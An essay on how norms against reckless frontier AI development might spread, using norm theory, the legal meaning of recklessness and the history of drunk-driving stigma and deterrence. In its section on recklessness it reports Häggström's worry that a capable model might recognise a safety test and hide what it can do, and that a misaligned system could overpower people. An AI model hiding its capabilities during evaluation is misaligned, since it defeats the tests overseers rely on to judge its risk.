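# How norms against reckless AI development could shift inside the industry

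## What makes a practice unacceptable, and what counts as reckless AI development

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Norms can change within a generation. Drunk driving, the case researchers have studied most closely, went from a common lapse to a disgrace. Some critics of the AI industry hope for a similar change in how companies build the most capable AI systems.

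The debate over reckless AI development concerns a few frontier companies, those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI is another. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could end in human extinction, yet they continue to build it. Critics call this reckless, and the companies answer that they have good reasons. A fairly exact definition of a norm helps in judging whether the critics' view could become the accepted one inside the industry.

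### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists call what most people do a descriptive norm, and what most people approve of an injunctive norm. The two often differ. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) describes an experiment that separated them in a hospital parking garage. The researchers put a handbill under the windshield wiper of each car and watched from hiding to see whether the 139 returning drivers dropped it on the ground. Most Americans strongly disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same for everyone, but the researchers scattered wrappers, cups and old handbills on the floor for some drivers and swept it clean for others. In the littered garage 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one.

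For some drivers, a member of the research team first walked past and dropped a handbill, which drew the driver's eye to the floor. The gap then widened, with 54% of drivers littering in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one. In the clean garage, 14% littered when the team member simply walked by, so seeing someone litter there seems to have made people litter less, if anything, though with so few drivers the drop could be chance. The evidence is stronger that visible conduct had a large effect on what people did, even though nearly all of them accepted the same rule.

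The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri puts both kinds of norm into one definition. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is a social norm for some type of situation if enough people in a group know that it applies there and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- they believe that enough of the others follow it (she calls this an empirical expectation);
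- they believe that enough of the others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation).

Some people need the threat of punishment to follow a norm, and others only need to feel that the expectation is legitimate. Either way, their preference for following it is conditional, which separates a social norm from a personal moral rule. Someone who would refuse bribes even if everybody else took them is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. A norm can therefore exist without anyone obeying it, since many people may be ready to follow it but hold back because they think others are not. Bicchieri cites a survey of Oregon landlords from the early 1970s in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords were.

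Why should a preference hang on other people in this way? Bicchieri's answer is that social norms deal with situations in which each person gains by cheating and everyone loses if all cheat. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In her version the money and the preferences look like this:

| Outcome for the player | Money | Rank if narrowly self-interested | Rank if following a norm of cooperation |
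|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 1st choice is elsewhere: 2nd | 1st |
| Both defect | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 4th | 4th |

A self-interested player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A norm follower prefers to cooperate if the other player cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two norm followers can therefore settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what each believes about the other.

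Disapproval works through sanctions, which are penalties that others impose for breaking a rule. Sanctions can be legal, such as a fine, or social, which in Bicchieri's account range from gossip to ostracism. Stigma is disapproval that attaches to a person or organization because of what they do, and makes them lose standing, friends, recruits or business. Law and stigma often discourage the same conduct, but not always.

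Speeding is illegal but tolerated. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed 2,699 American drivers and found that roughly half had driven 15 miles per hour over a freeway limit in the previous 30 days. Speeding drew less social disapproval than any other risky behavior in the survey. About 62% of drivers expected the police to catch them for speeding like that, and 63% thought the police would likely catch people who drive after drinking, yet only 7% had driven after drinking. Fear of the police therefore explains little of the gap between the two behaviors. Part of the gap exists because anyone can speed on any trip, and the heavier penalties for driving after drinking may also contribute. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026) found that many drivers follow an unofficial limit about 10 miles per hour above the posted one.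 Drivers often regarded going slower than the traffic as a problem in itself, and 49% thought it safer to keep up with the flow than to obey the limit. Both of Bicchieri's expectations favor breaking the law in this case.

Adultery in New York is the reverse case. CBS News' *New York repeals 1907 law that criminalized adultery* reports that the state repealed the seldom-used law in November 2024. But Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) found that nine in ten US adults call affairs morally wrong, and people who have them can still lose friends and standing. Getting people to despise a practice is therefore a separate task from outlawing it.

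### How a new norm spreads

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a widely used account of how norms take hold, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. They drew mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war. Different people act in each stage, and for different reasons.

Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who campaign to make others see a practice as wrong. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was so shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped to found what became the Red Cross and to win protection for the wounded and for medics. Such people often gain nothing from the effort, and Finnemore and Sikkink explain their motives by empathy, altruism and belief in the idea. They need an organization to work from and the right words to describe the practice.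 Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little headway until they called it mutilation and violence against women. Norm entrepreneurs may also have to break current standards of proper behavior in order to challenge them, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and chained themselves to fences.

In a norm cascade, the new norm spreads quickly because each government that adopts it adds to the pressure on the rest. Adopters use praise, censure and sometimes material penalties, while international organizations and campaign networks publicize violations. Governments then join because they want legitimacy at home and abroad, want to belong, or want others to think well of them, even if the original argument hasn't convinced them. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but after 1930 countries did so with no domestic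 pressure.

A norm is internalized when people stop arguing about it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Professions train their members to take norms for granted, and habit reinforces this.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that a norm rarely tips into a cascade before one-third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of those then existing, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on land mines reached 60 states, again about a third, in May 1997, and by their count 124 states had accepted the treaty that December. Reaching one-third doesn't guarantee a cascade, though, and both examples are norms that succeeded, so they don't show how many others reached a third and stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink also say that nobody had yet explained why tipping happens.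 Bicchieri's definition suggests one reason, which experimenters have since explored in small groups. People differ in how many others they count as "enough", so each new adopter may satisfy somebody else's condition.

Who adopts a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France produced land mines, so they gave something up by renouncing them, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. By the same reasoning, a pledge from a company that trains no frontier models means little. Only a handful of companies train such models, so "one-third" means about two of them, and the figure is not much of a guide.

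Some norms seem to spread more easily than others. Finnemore and Sikkink report evidence that clear, specific norms do better, as do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short. Many of the same campaigners worked for suffrage and for temperance, but temperance never won wide acceptance. Norms against smoking gained force once people learned that secondhand smoke harmed bystanders. This is discouraging for critics of AI companies, because the harm they fear most lies in the future and the steps leading to it are disputed. Not every scholar accepts that a norm's content decides whether it spreads. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that they are no more terrible than other weapons that never attracted such a ban.

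The model describes states, which limits how well it applies to companies, since they can lose customers to a rival or go bankrupt. Finnemore and Sikkink note that legal scholars had found the same pattern inside countries, such as in the end of dueling among Southern gentlemen in the United States, so the idea is not confined to diplomacy. They also stress that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that a new norm always has to compete with older ones. Inside a technology company, the older norm may well be that shipping first is admirable.

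Acceptance can also fall. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026), the shares of Americans who find gambling and birth control morally acceptable each fell by at least six points in a year, to record lows of 57% and 83%. Both had held fairly steady for most of the time Gallup had asked about them.

### What makes a risk reckless

In ordinary speech "reckless" can mean little more than careless, but lawyers use it more narrowly. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Justice Elena Kagan quoted this definition in a case described in the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021). Australia's criminal code borrows the concept. According to a guide from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, whether a risk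 was unjustifiable is a question of fact that depends on the circumstances known to the person who took it. Recklessness, then, is knowingly exposing others to a serious and unjustified risk. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knowingly takes a serious risk but isn't reckless, because the risk is justified.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström applies the idea to AI with a story about a taxi. A passenger is riding with two close family members when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump it to save five minutes, but any sane passenger would decline because there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

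Häggström was writing as OpenAI prepared to release its model GPT-5. The danger he describes starts with misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. He argues that a misaligned system far more capable than people could come into conflict with them and win. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors, could produce such systems quickly and leave little time to correct mistakes.

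Häggström names three differences between the taxi and the AI company. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability in the AI case, the stakes are vastly larger, and the taxi driver asks for consent while the company does not. He thinks all three are reasons for the company to show more restraint than the driver. The point about stakes is weaker than it looks, because the benefits grow along with the dangers. The taxi story is persuasive because five minutes is worth so little, whereas Häggström grants that a new AI model might do a great deal of good. Consent is also hard to require from everyone, since no large engineering project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto, so he asks for democratic consent instead of individual consent.

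A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, though Häggström is wary of basing a moral judgment on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that such a limit cannot apply to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or just under one half. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. He admits this is a personal judgment but thinks the burden of proof lies with the developers.

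Their main tool for meeting it is the safety framework, a published company policy that says which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt. Under OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, the company tested models' capabilities in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. It rated each area from Low to Critical, and the highest rating determined whether it could release the model. Anthropic and Google adopted similar policies. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, and Häggström doubts the tests behind them, partly because a capable model might recognize a test and hide what it can do.

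AI companies and their critics disagree mainly about one part of the definition of recklessness, whether the risk is unjustified. The companies' leaders know of the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Both signed a public statement on extinction risk that year, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A risk of that size is serious by any standard. The companies' main justification is that less careful rivals would otherwise develop advanced AI first. Häggström sees that belief in the industry's history, in which distrust of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. He suspects that market incentives and a confident "we can handle it" culture also play a part, though he concedes that he is speculating about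 other people's minds. He insists that explaining why the companies carry on does not excuse them.

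## How drunk driving came to be blamed on drivers

Drunk driving was illegal in the United States long before most people considered it disgraceful. *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities* notes that New York passed the first law against it in 1910. For most of the century that followed, people regarded it much as they regard speeding now. In *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, the physician and historian Barron Lerner writes that drunk drivers who had seriously injured or killed someone often pleaded guilty to misdemeanors or traffic violations. Police and prosecutors called the deaths "accidents" and said the victims had been "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Driving drunk was almost a rite of passage for men in their twenties and thirties.

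Lerner traces part of the problem to the suburbs. Before the Second World War, most Americans who drank in public did so in city bars and could take public transportation home. In the 1950s, millions of people moved to places where they drove home after an evening out.

### What experts knew, and why it changed little

In 1968 the federal government sent Congress the *Alcohol and Highway Safety Report*, which estimated that alcohol played a part in 800,000 crashes and 25,000 deaths a year. Lerner credits the report to the epidemiologist William Haddon Jr. and A. Benjamin Kelley.

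The evidence behind the report was good, because chemical tests had replaced guesses based on slurred speech and staggering. The National Highway Safety Bureau's *Alcohol Safety Countermeasures Program* (1970) summarized it. When researchers stopped drivers at the times and places where fatal crashes tended to happen, about 2% had a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) above 0.10 percent, the federal standard for intoxication at the time. The figure was 12% among drivers who died in crashes that were not their fault, and 53% among those who died in crashes that were.

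The Bureau's officials aimed their program at "problem drinkers" instead of using these numbers to turn the public against driving after drinking. They estimated that problem drinkers made up 7% of drivers, and blamed them for two-thirds of the deaths. About three-quarters of drivers drank, and the officials observed that general campaigns against drinking and driving "fail to gain strong public support" because they seemed to accuse all of them. The officials also complained that the country would have acted at once if two or three airliners had crashed every week from a single known cause, but had not responded that way to about 500 deaths a week on the roads.

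A decade later, *Drinking-Driver Problem* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that governments and private groups were spending millions of dollars on the problem, but about half of road deaths still involved alcohol. It concluded that the main obstacle was society's general acceptance of drinking and driving.

Bicchieri's account of norms helps explain why the experts had so little effect. Drivers saw their friends drive home from parties after drinking and expected nobody to object if they did the same. An estimate of 25,000 deaths did not change what they saw or expected. The many Americans who sometimes drove after a few drinks also had a reason not to condemn it, and the government was telling them that alcoholics were the real culprits.

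### What the victims' groups did

In 1978 a drunk driver with an open can of beer between his legs killed two teenagers in upstate New York. Doris Aiken, a journalist, founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers in response. Two years later a driver in Fair Oaks, California, hit 13-year-old Cari Lightner from behind as she walked to a church carnival, killed her, and fled. Her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD). According to MADD's online history, the driver was a repeat offender who had left jail two days earlier after another drunk-driving arrest. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison but let him serve the time in a work camp and a halfway house, according to vLex's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving*. By 1985 MADD had more than 300 chapters and, by Lerner's count, 600,000 volunteers.

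Lightner and Aiken were norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, but they worked very differently from the experts. Lightner drew attention to one victim, her daughter, whose photograph she carried as she lobbied in California. In her first public speech, at a traffic safety conference in 1980, she described a freckled girl killed by a drunk driver and revealed only at the end that the girl was her daughter. Reporters ran out to call their photographers. Cindi Lamb joined her from Maryland, where a repeat offender had hit Lamb's car and paralyzed her five-month-old daughter, Laura. MADD's chapters held candlelight vigils, and in 1983 NBC broadcast a television film about Lightner.

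It mattered that nobody could blame these children for what happened to them. *It's a Bit of a Double-Edged Sword*, a study of bereaved mothers who campaign to change drug policy, contrasts them with the parents in MADD. Most MADD parents had lost a child because of someone else's conduct, whereas some people partly blame those who die from drugs for their own deaths.

The campaigners also insisted that someone was to blame for each death. From the mid-1980s MADD said "crash" and refused to say "accident", arguing that driving drunk is a choice and a violent crime. The federal Department of Transportation dropped "accident" from its communications in 1997. MADD had changed the last word of its name from "Drivers" to "Driving" in 1984 to show that it opposed the act and not the person, but the distinction was hard to maintain. Lerner writes that people came to see offenders as criminals and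 even "murderers". On MADD's 25th anniversary its president, Glynn Birch, said that drunk driving had been "the last socially acceptable form of murder in America" in 1980, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving celebrates its 25th anniversary*.

MADD organized volunteers to monitor court cases, because disapproval alone would not have changed what happened there. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that the volunteers found judges frequently failed to impose the full license suspension the law provided. Activists then pushed for laws that let a state's motor vehicle department suspend a license at the time of arrest, without waiting for a judge, and 40 states eventually passed them. Over the same period, the number of drunk-driving bills in state legislatures rose fivefold and media coverage grew substantially, according to *Preventing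 Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* (Voas and Fell, 2011). Lerner counts more than 700 new state laws by the mid-1980s.

State legislators whom the victims had not persuaded acted when federal money was at stake. A 1982 law offered states $125 million in grants for measures such as lowering the legal limit from 0.15 to 0.10. In 1984 Congress went further and threatened to withhold part of the highway construction funds of any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988, since even a governor who thought the higher drinking age was silly needed money to build roads.

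MADD also offered drinkers an easy way to comply. It was using the phrase "designated driver" by 1986 and spent the following years popularizing it. Friends could still drink together as long as one of them stayed sober, so each had to go without alcohol only occasionally, whereas temperance campaigners had asked people to give it up entirely. By the early 2000s, more than 40% of young adults surveyed in Montana said they always chose a sober driver before going out to drink, according to Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* (2024). They thought only 30% of their peers did so.

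The movement was also politically lucky, because for several years both left and right had reasons to support it. Lerner points out that it borrowed its methods from the civil rights and feminist movements, while its demands suited the Reagan era's concern with crime and victims' rights. The drinks industry and libertarians resisted it.

### The "killer drunk"

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield thought that people had to learn to blame drunk driving on the driver. *Drinking and Driving*, an encyclopedia article by the criminologist Ross Homel, summarizes his argument. Behind drunk-driving laws, Gusfield saw the image of the "killer drunk", a morally flawed person who threatens innocent lives for his own pleasure and has little in common with the social drinker who knows his limits.

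A road death usually has several causes, and a reformer could start with any of them. A drunk driver may have been drinking at a suburban tavern with a huge parking lot and no bus service, then hit a rigid pole in a car that didn't protect its occupants. Another sociologist, H. Laurence Ross, contrasted the view that blames drunken villains with a public health view that looks at how a society organizes drinking and transportation. Supporters of the public health view want fewer alcohol outlets, better buses, and cars and roadsides that make mistakes less deadly. Ralph Nader had already argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that car makers, not the "nut behind the wheel", were the culprits in highway deaths, according to the Federal Highway Administration's history of the period.

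The 1970 federal program partly supports Gusfield's argument. Officials distinguished sharply between problem drinkers and social drinkers, partly because they expected the public to accept a campaign against problem drinkers. They also had evidence for the distinction, since most of the drinking drivers who died in crashes they caused had very high alcohol levels.

Current data only partly fit the image. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts a driver as alcohol-impaired at a BAC of 0.08 or more. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) reports that, of the people who died in crashes involving such drivers in 2024, 68% died in a crash where a driver had a BAC of at least 0.15. But only 6% of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes had a drunk-driving conviction from the previous five years. Of the dead, 61% were impaired drivers themselves, 12% were their passengers,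 and 27% were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. Cari Lightner's death was therefore unusual both in who died and in who was driving. Seat belts would also have saved some of the dead, since 64% of the impaired car and light-truck drivers who died, and whose belt use was known, were not wearing one.

But MADD also took on the alcohol trade. Lerner calls the drinking age of 21 MADD's greatest accomplishment, and that law works by restricting whom shops and bars can serve. Gusfield's critique applies better to how the public saw drunk driving than to everything the campaigners did about it.

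### How much changed

Attitudes did shift. In a 1993 NHTSA survey of more than 4,000 Americans, reported in the agency's *Traffic Tech*, 74% thought people should not drive after drinking any alcohol, and about 82% considered other people's drunk driving a major threat to themselves or their families. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the general acceptance that GAO had described in 1979, though GAO had not asked the same questions. Behavior lagged behind attitudes. In a 1988 study that Homel cites, 24% of American drivers admitted driving after four or more drinks in the past year, compared with 2% of Norwegians.

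Success against drunk driving is usually measured in deaths. According to Works in Progress, drunk-driving deaths in the United Kingdom fell by 85%, from 1,450 in 1980 to 220 in 2020. Total road deaths fell from around 6,000 to 1,500 over the same period, which means that deaths not involving drunk driving fell by 72%, from about 4,550 to 1,280. Improvements in cars, roads and hospitals probably account for part of the fall in both.

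If drunk-driving deaths had fallen only as fast as other road deaths, about 410 people would have died in 2020 instead of 220. The general improvement in road safety would then account for roughly 1,040 of the 1,230 fewer deaths, and changes specific to drinking for the other 190 or so. This split is rough. For instance, drunk drivers may have benefited less than others from safer cars because fewer of them wear seat belts, in which case changes in drinking and driving would account for more of the fall. Better cars and hospitals affect collision counts less than death counts, and collision counts also suggest an effect specific to drinking. Drunk-driving collisions fell by 78% between 1979 and 2024, compared with 60% for all collisions, according to the official statistics in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026).

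American totals need more care because published figures for the same year can differ by thousands. NHTSA used to report "alcohol-related" deaths, which its *Alcohol-Related Crashes and Fatalities* defines as deaths in any crash where a driver, pedestrian or cyclist had a BAC of at least 0.01. That total would include a drunk pedestrian killed by a sober driver. The agency now mostly reports "alcohol-impaired" deaths, from crashes where a driver had a BAC of 0.08 or higher, but neither term means that alcohol caused the crash.

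| Deaths in US crashes where | 1982 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| a driver, pedestrian or cyclist had any measurable alcohol ("alcohol-related") | 26,172 | 16,885 |
| a driver had any measurable alcohol | 24,025 | 15,985 |
| a driver had a BAC of 0.08 or more ("alcohol-impaired") | 21,113 | 13,582 |

The 1982 figures come from *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* for the broadest definition and from NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired Driving Estimates* for the other two. Many drivers in fatal crashes are never tested for alcohol, so NHTSA has to estimate their results. It changed its method in 2001, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatalities by Highest Driver Blood Alcohol Concentration (BAC) in Highway Crashes* explains. That change probably accounts for the older alcohol-related total for 1982, 25,165, in *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*.

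Popular accounts sometimes mix these series or misdate them. Works in Progress compares about 28,000 American drunk-driving deaths in 1980 with 11,654 in 2020, but the first figure appears to be a broad count and the second a narrow one. Lerner writes that deaths fell from 25,000 to 17,000 by 1985, but *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* shows that alcohol-related deaths did not fall to about 17,000 until 1995.

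With one definition throughout, the American record looks quite different from the British one:

| | United Kingdom, 1980 to 2020 | United States, 1982 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk-driving deaths | 1,450 to 220 (down 85%) | 21,113 to 11,904 (down 44%) |
| Other road deaths | about 4,550 to 1,280 (down 72%) | 22,832 to 27,350 (up 20%) |
| Drunk-driving share of all road deaths | 24% to 15% | 48% to 30% |

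Road deaths that did not involve alcohol rose in the United States largely because Americans drove much more. Per mile driven, they fell by 19% between 1982 and 2002, while alcohol-related deaths fell by 62%. General improvements in road safety therefore explain less of the decline in drunk-driving deaths in the United States than in Britain. But the share of road deaths that involved a drunk driver fell by a little under two-fifths in both countries.

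The share of road deaths involving drunk driving stopped falling long ago in both Great Britain and the United States. In Great Britain it dropped from 26% in 1979 to 15% in 1989 and has stayed between 12% and 18% since. NHTSA's *Persons Killed, by Highest Driver Blood Alcohol Concentration (BAC) in the Crash* puts the American share at 30% in 1997, 2011 and 2024. American drunk-driving deaths reached a low of 9,865 in 2011, then climbed to 13,599 in 2021 before falling again. If stigma caused the early declines in the share, it has been enough to sustain them but not to lower the share further.

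Much of the early decline was probably not MADD's doing. NHTSA's *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005* (Dang, 2008) modeled the proportion of drivers in fatal crashes who had a BAC of 0.08 or more. The modeled proportion stayed at 34.9% if the population, drinking and the law didn't change, but fell to 21.4% by 1998 when all three changes were included. Of that drop of 13.5 percentage points, an aging population and a growing share of women among drivers accounted for 7.5 points, since older people and women are less likely to drive drunk. New state laws accounted for 5.5 points and lower alcohol consumption for the remaining half point.

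Dang did not estimate the effect of activism separately because she could not readily obtain the number of MADD chapters by state and year. She suggests that part of the effect she credits to the laws belongs to the publicity and enforcement around them. She did not measure stigma either, so if disapproval grew while states were passing laws, her estimate of the laws' effect would include some of the effect of disapproval. Homel notes a further complication, as do Voas and Fell: drunk driving also declined in many other industrialized countries, whose governments had tried quite different policies.

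Roadside breath tests give firmer evidence that Americans changed their habits. Researchers stopped and tested drivers late on Friday and Saturday nights in 1973, 1986 and 1996. The proportion with any alcohol in their blood fell by 53% between the first survey and the last, according to *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. Safer cars cannot explain that drop, but the surveys don't show how much of it came from shame and how much from fear of the police.

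### What AI critics have to work with

MADD could show legislators a photograph of a child and name the driver who killed her. Critics of frontier AI companies have no victims to show for the catastrophe they fear most, because it has not happened. They are worse off than Haddon was in 1968, since he could at least count the dead and test their blood. Like MADD, though, they can point out that most of the people at risk never chose to be. Nearer harms from AI may produce identifiable victims, but a campaign built on those cases could end up stigmatizing a different practice from the one that risks catastrophe.

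A culprit is harder to identify in AI development than in drunk driving because large teams build a frontier model and no single employee decides to take the risk, whereas a drunk driver decides alone. But there are only a few such companies, and their leaders are famous, so they are easier to single out than millions of drivers. Gusfield's warning applies here too, because blaming a few reckless executives could draw attention away from the investors, customers and governments that reward them for speed, much as blaming the killer drunk drew attention away from taverns and roads.

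Drunk driving and reckless AI development differ most in how much people must give up to do the right thing. A designated driver gives up a few drinks and everyone still gets home, whereas a frontier company that stops training new models gives up the product it exists to build, and its leaders expect a less careful rival to build it anyway. A narrower demand, such as holding back a model until it passes an outside safety test, would be more like asking someone to be the designated driver, because the company could meet it and stay in business.

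## How enforcement and disapproval strengthen each other

Anyone who hopes to repeat the decline in drunk driving elsewhere needs to know whether drivers came to fear the police or to feel ashamed. Reformers most need inspectors and penalties if fear was the main cause, but a campaign might succeed without a law if shame was. Studies of deterrence suggest that the fear of being caught and punished worked quickly and then wore off. There is less evidence about disapproval on its own, though a few cases suggest that it does little when nobody is ever penalized.

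### Crackdowns that worked and then wore off

The sociologist H. Laurence Ross spent much of the 1970s and early 1980s checking whether new drunk-driving laws saved lives. Most of these laws followed a model from Norway (1936) and Sweden (1941). Older laws banned driving while "intoxicated", which police had to prove from the driver's behavior. The Scandinavian model instead set a blood alcohol limit, so a chemical test could prove the offense.

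Britain adopted such a law in 1967. Ross and LaFree's *Deterrence in Criminology and Social Policy* reports that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by more than half almost at once, while casualties at hours when few people drink did not. The effect had disappeared within about two years. In 1975 the chief constable of Cheshire, an English county, told his officers to demand a breath test whenever the law allowed one. The local press found out and treated it as a campaign, and serious injuries and deaths dropped for the month it lasted.

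The French law of July 12, 1978 was a more promising test of deterrence because it let police test every driver who came through a roadblock, whereas in Britain a drunk driver who drove normally could expect to get home unnoticed. But the French drank more alcohol per person than people in any other country, and wine merchants and civil libertarians fought the law.

Ross, McCleary and Epperlein (1981), in *Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France*, evaluated France's drunk-driving law with an interrupted time series. They worked out the pattern in monthly counts of crashes, injuries and deaths before the law, then measured how far the counts departed from it afterwards. Since drunk driving is most common on weekend nights, they expected the largest drop then and little change midweek.

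| Monthly count | Average | Change in the first month | Time until 95% of the effect had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road deaths | 1,111 | down 155 (14%) | 12.9 months |
| Deaths on Friday and Saturday nights, mainly rural areas | 78 | down 28 (35%) | 8.2 months |
| Injury crashes on the same nights and roads | 518 | down 181 (35%) | 9.6 months |
| Deaths from Tuesday to Thursday, mainly rural areas | 248 | up 80 (32%), not statistically significant | no reliable effect |

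The law prevented an estimated 694 deaths before its effect wore off. Injury crashes fell by 16% in the north, where alcohol problems were common, but by only 8% in the south, where they were rarer. The southern drop could be due to chance. Wine sales did not change, so the French seem to have kept drinking but, for a while, driven less often after drinking.

The fading was partly built into the analysis. Ross had seen effects fade in other countries, so he and his co-authors fitted a model in which the effect starts at full strength and then shrinks. The data still determined how fast it shrank, and a lasting effect would have shown up as a very slow decline. The midweek comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a moderate fall could easily go unnoticed in a series where a 32% jump might be chance.

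Approval of the law evidently wasn't enough to keep people following it. The public still favored its provisions by nearly four to one in January 1979, when most of its effect had already gone. Ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain why the effect faded, since 97% of French adults had heard of it by August 1978.

*Deterrence of the Drinking Driver* (Ross, 1981) reviewed laws and police campaigns in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They nearly always reduced drunk driving in the short run, but "in no case" did the effect seem permanent. Ross thought that publicity made drivers overestimate their risk of being caught at first, and that they learned how low it was after driving home drunk a few times and meeting no police. Ross and LaFree judged that most of these measures had raised the chance of punishment only "from 'negligible' to 'trivial' levels". By their figures,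 a drunk driver caused a death about once in a third of a million miles, so drivers' experience also suggested that driving drunk was safe.

This explanation fits the timing, but Ross and LaFree acknowledge that researchers had rarely asked drivers how likely they thought they were to be caught. In *Social Control Through Deterrence*, Ross (1984) doubted that governments could afford to raise the real risk of being caught enough to keep people afraid. He put more hope in public health measures such as safer cars and roads.

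### The Scandinavian puzzle

Norway and Sweden seemed to contradict Ross, since they had strict laws and apparently little drunk driving for decades. Ross's 1975 paper "The Scandinavian Myth" argued that the laws' reputation was unsupported, because nobody had evaluated them when they came in and later research had failed to demonstrate an effect. Ross and LaFree add that the original laws were small additions to a growing set of restrictions on alcohol and attracted little notice at the time. They produced no sudden break like the ones in Britain and France.

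An econometric analysis challenged Ross in 1982. It used data from different years and places to separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of drinking, traffic, road quality and the mix of vehicles. Enforcement may reduce crashes, but a government may also enforce the law harder where crashes are common, which can make effective policing look useless. The analysis supported deterrence once it allowed for such two-way links. This result depends heavily on how the links are modeled, so the analysis weakened Ross's case without settling the matter. It also confirmed that Norwegians and Swedes drank far less than people in most other countries, which would keep drunk driving down under any law.

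A law might also work too slowly for Ross's method to detect. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes argued that criminal law not only frightens people but also shapes their moral views and habits over the long run. *Deterring Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (1986) reports a survey of 1,012 Norwegian and 1,000 American drivers that tends to support him. The Norwegians knew the law better, felt more strongly that drunk driving was wrong, and were more likely to obey. But a single survey cannot show whether Norwegians condemned drunk driving because they had lived under a strict law for half a century, or passed the law because they already condemned it.

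*Bridging a historical gap*, by Pechansky, Chandran and Sousa, looked for the same connection across six countries. The researchers described a case to road safety professionals in each country: a man drives home drunk from a pub, is stopped at a roadblock and refuses a breath test, citing his constitutional rights. Professionals in Norway and Australia expected the police to have the final word and the penalty to be severe. Those in Brazil and Mexico described loopholes, appeals and penalties that courts seldom impose. The researchers concluded that drunk driving carried more stigma in Norway, Australia and the United States, which had all passed drunk-driving laws before the 1960s. They suggest that decades of dependable enforcement taught people to regard drunk driving as deviant, and that this stigma in turn lets the police enforce the law.

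The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Pechansky and colleagues used a convenience sample of professionals and call the correlations "murky". The three countries with early laws are also by far the richest of the six, and rich countries have safer roads for many reasons. Alcohol played a part in 32% of American road deaths and 23% of Mexican ones. This is the reverse of what the theory predicts, although such figures are unreliable in some of these countries.

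### What a heavier penalty does to people who get caught

It is hard to isolate a law's effect by comparing years or countries, because many other things can differ between them. The economist Benjamin Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, avoided this problem by using police records from Washington State. Since 1999, drivers there with a blood alcohol content of 0.08 or more have faced the penalties for drunk driving. The police machines measure to three decimal places, and no one can control their drinking precisely enough to register 0.079 instead of 0.080. Drivers just below and just above the limit are therefore about equally drunk, and it is largely a matter of luck which of them face the full penalty.

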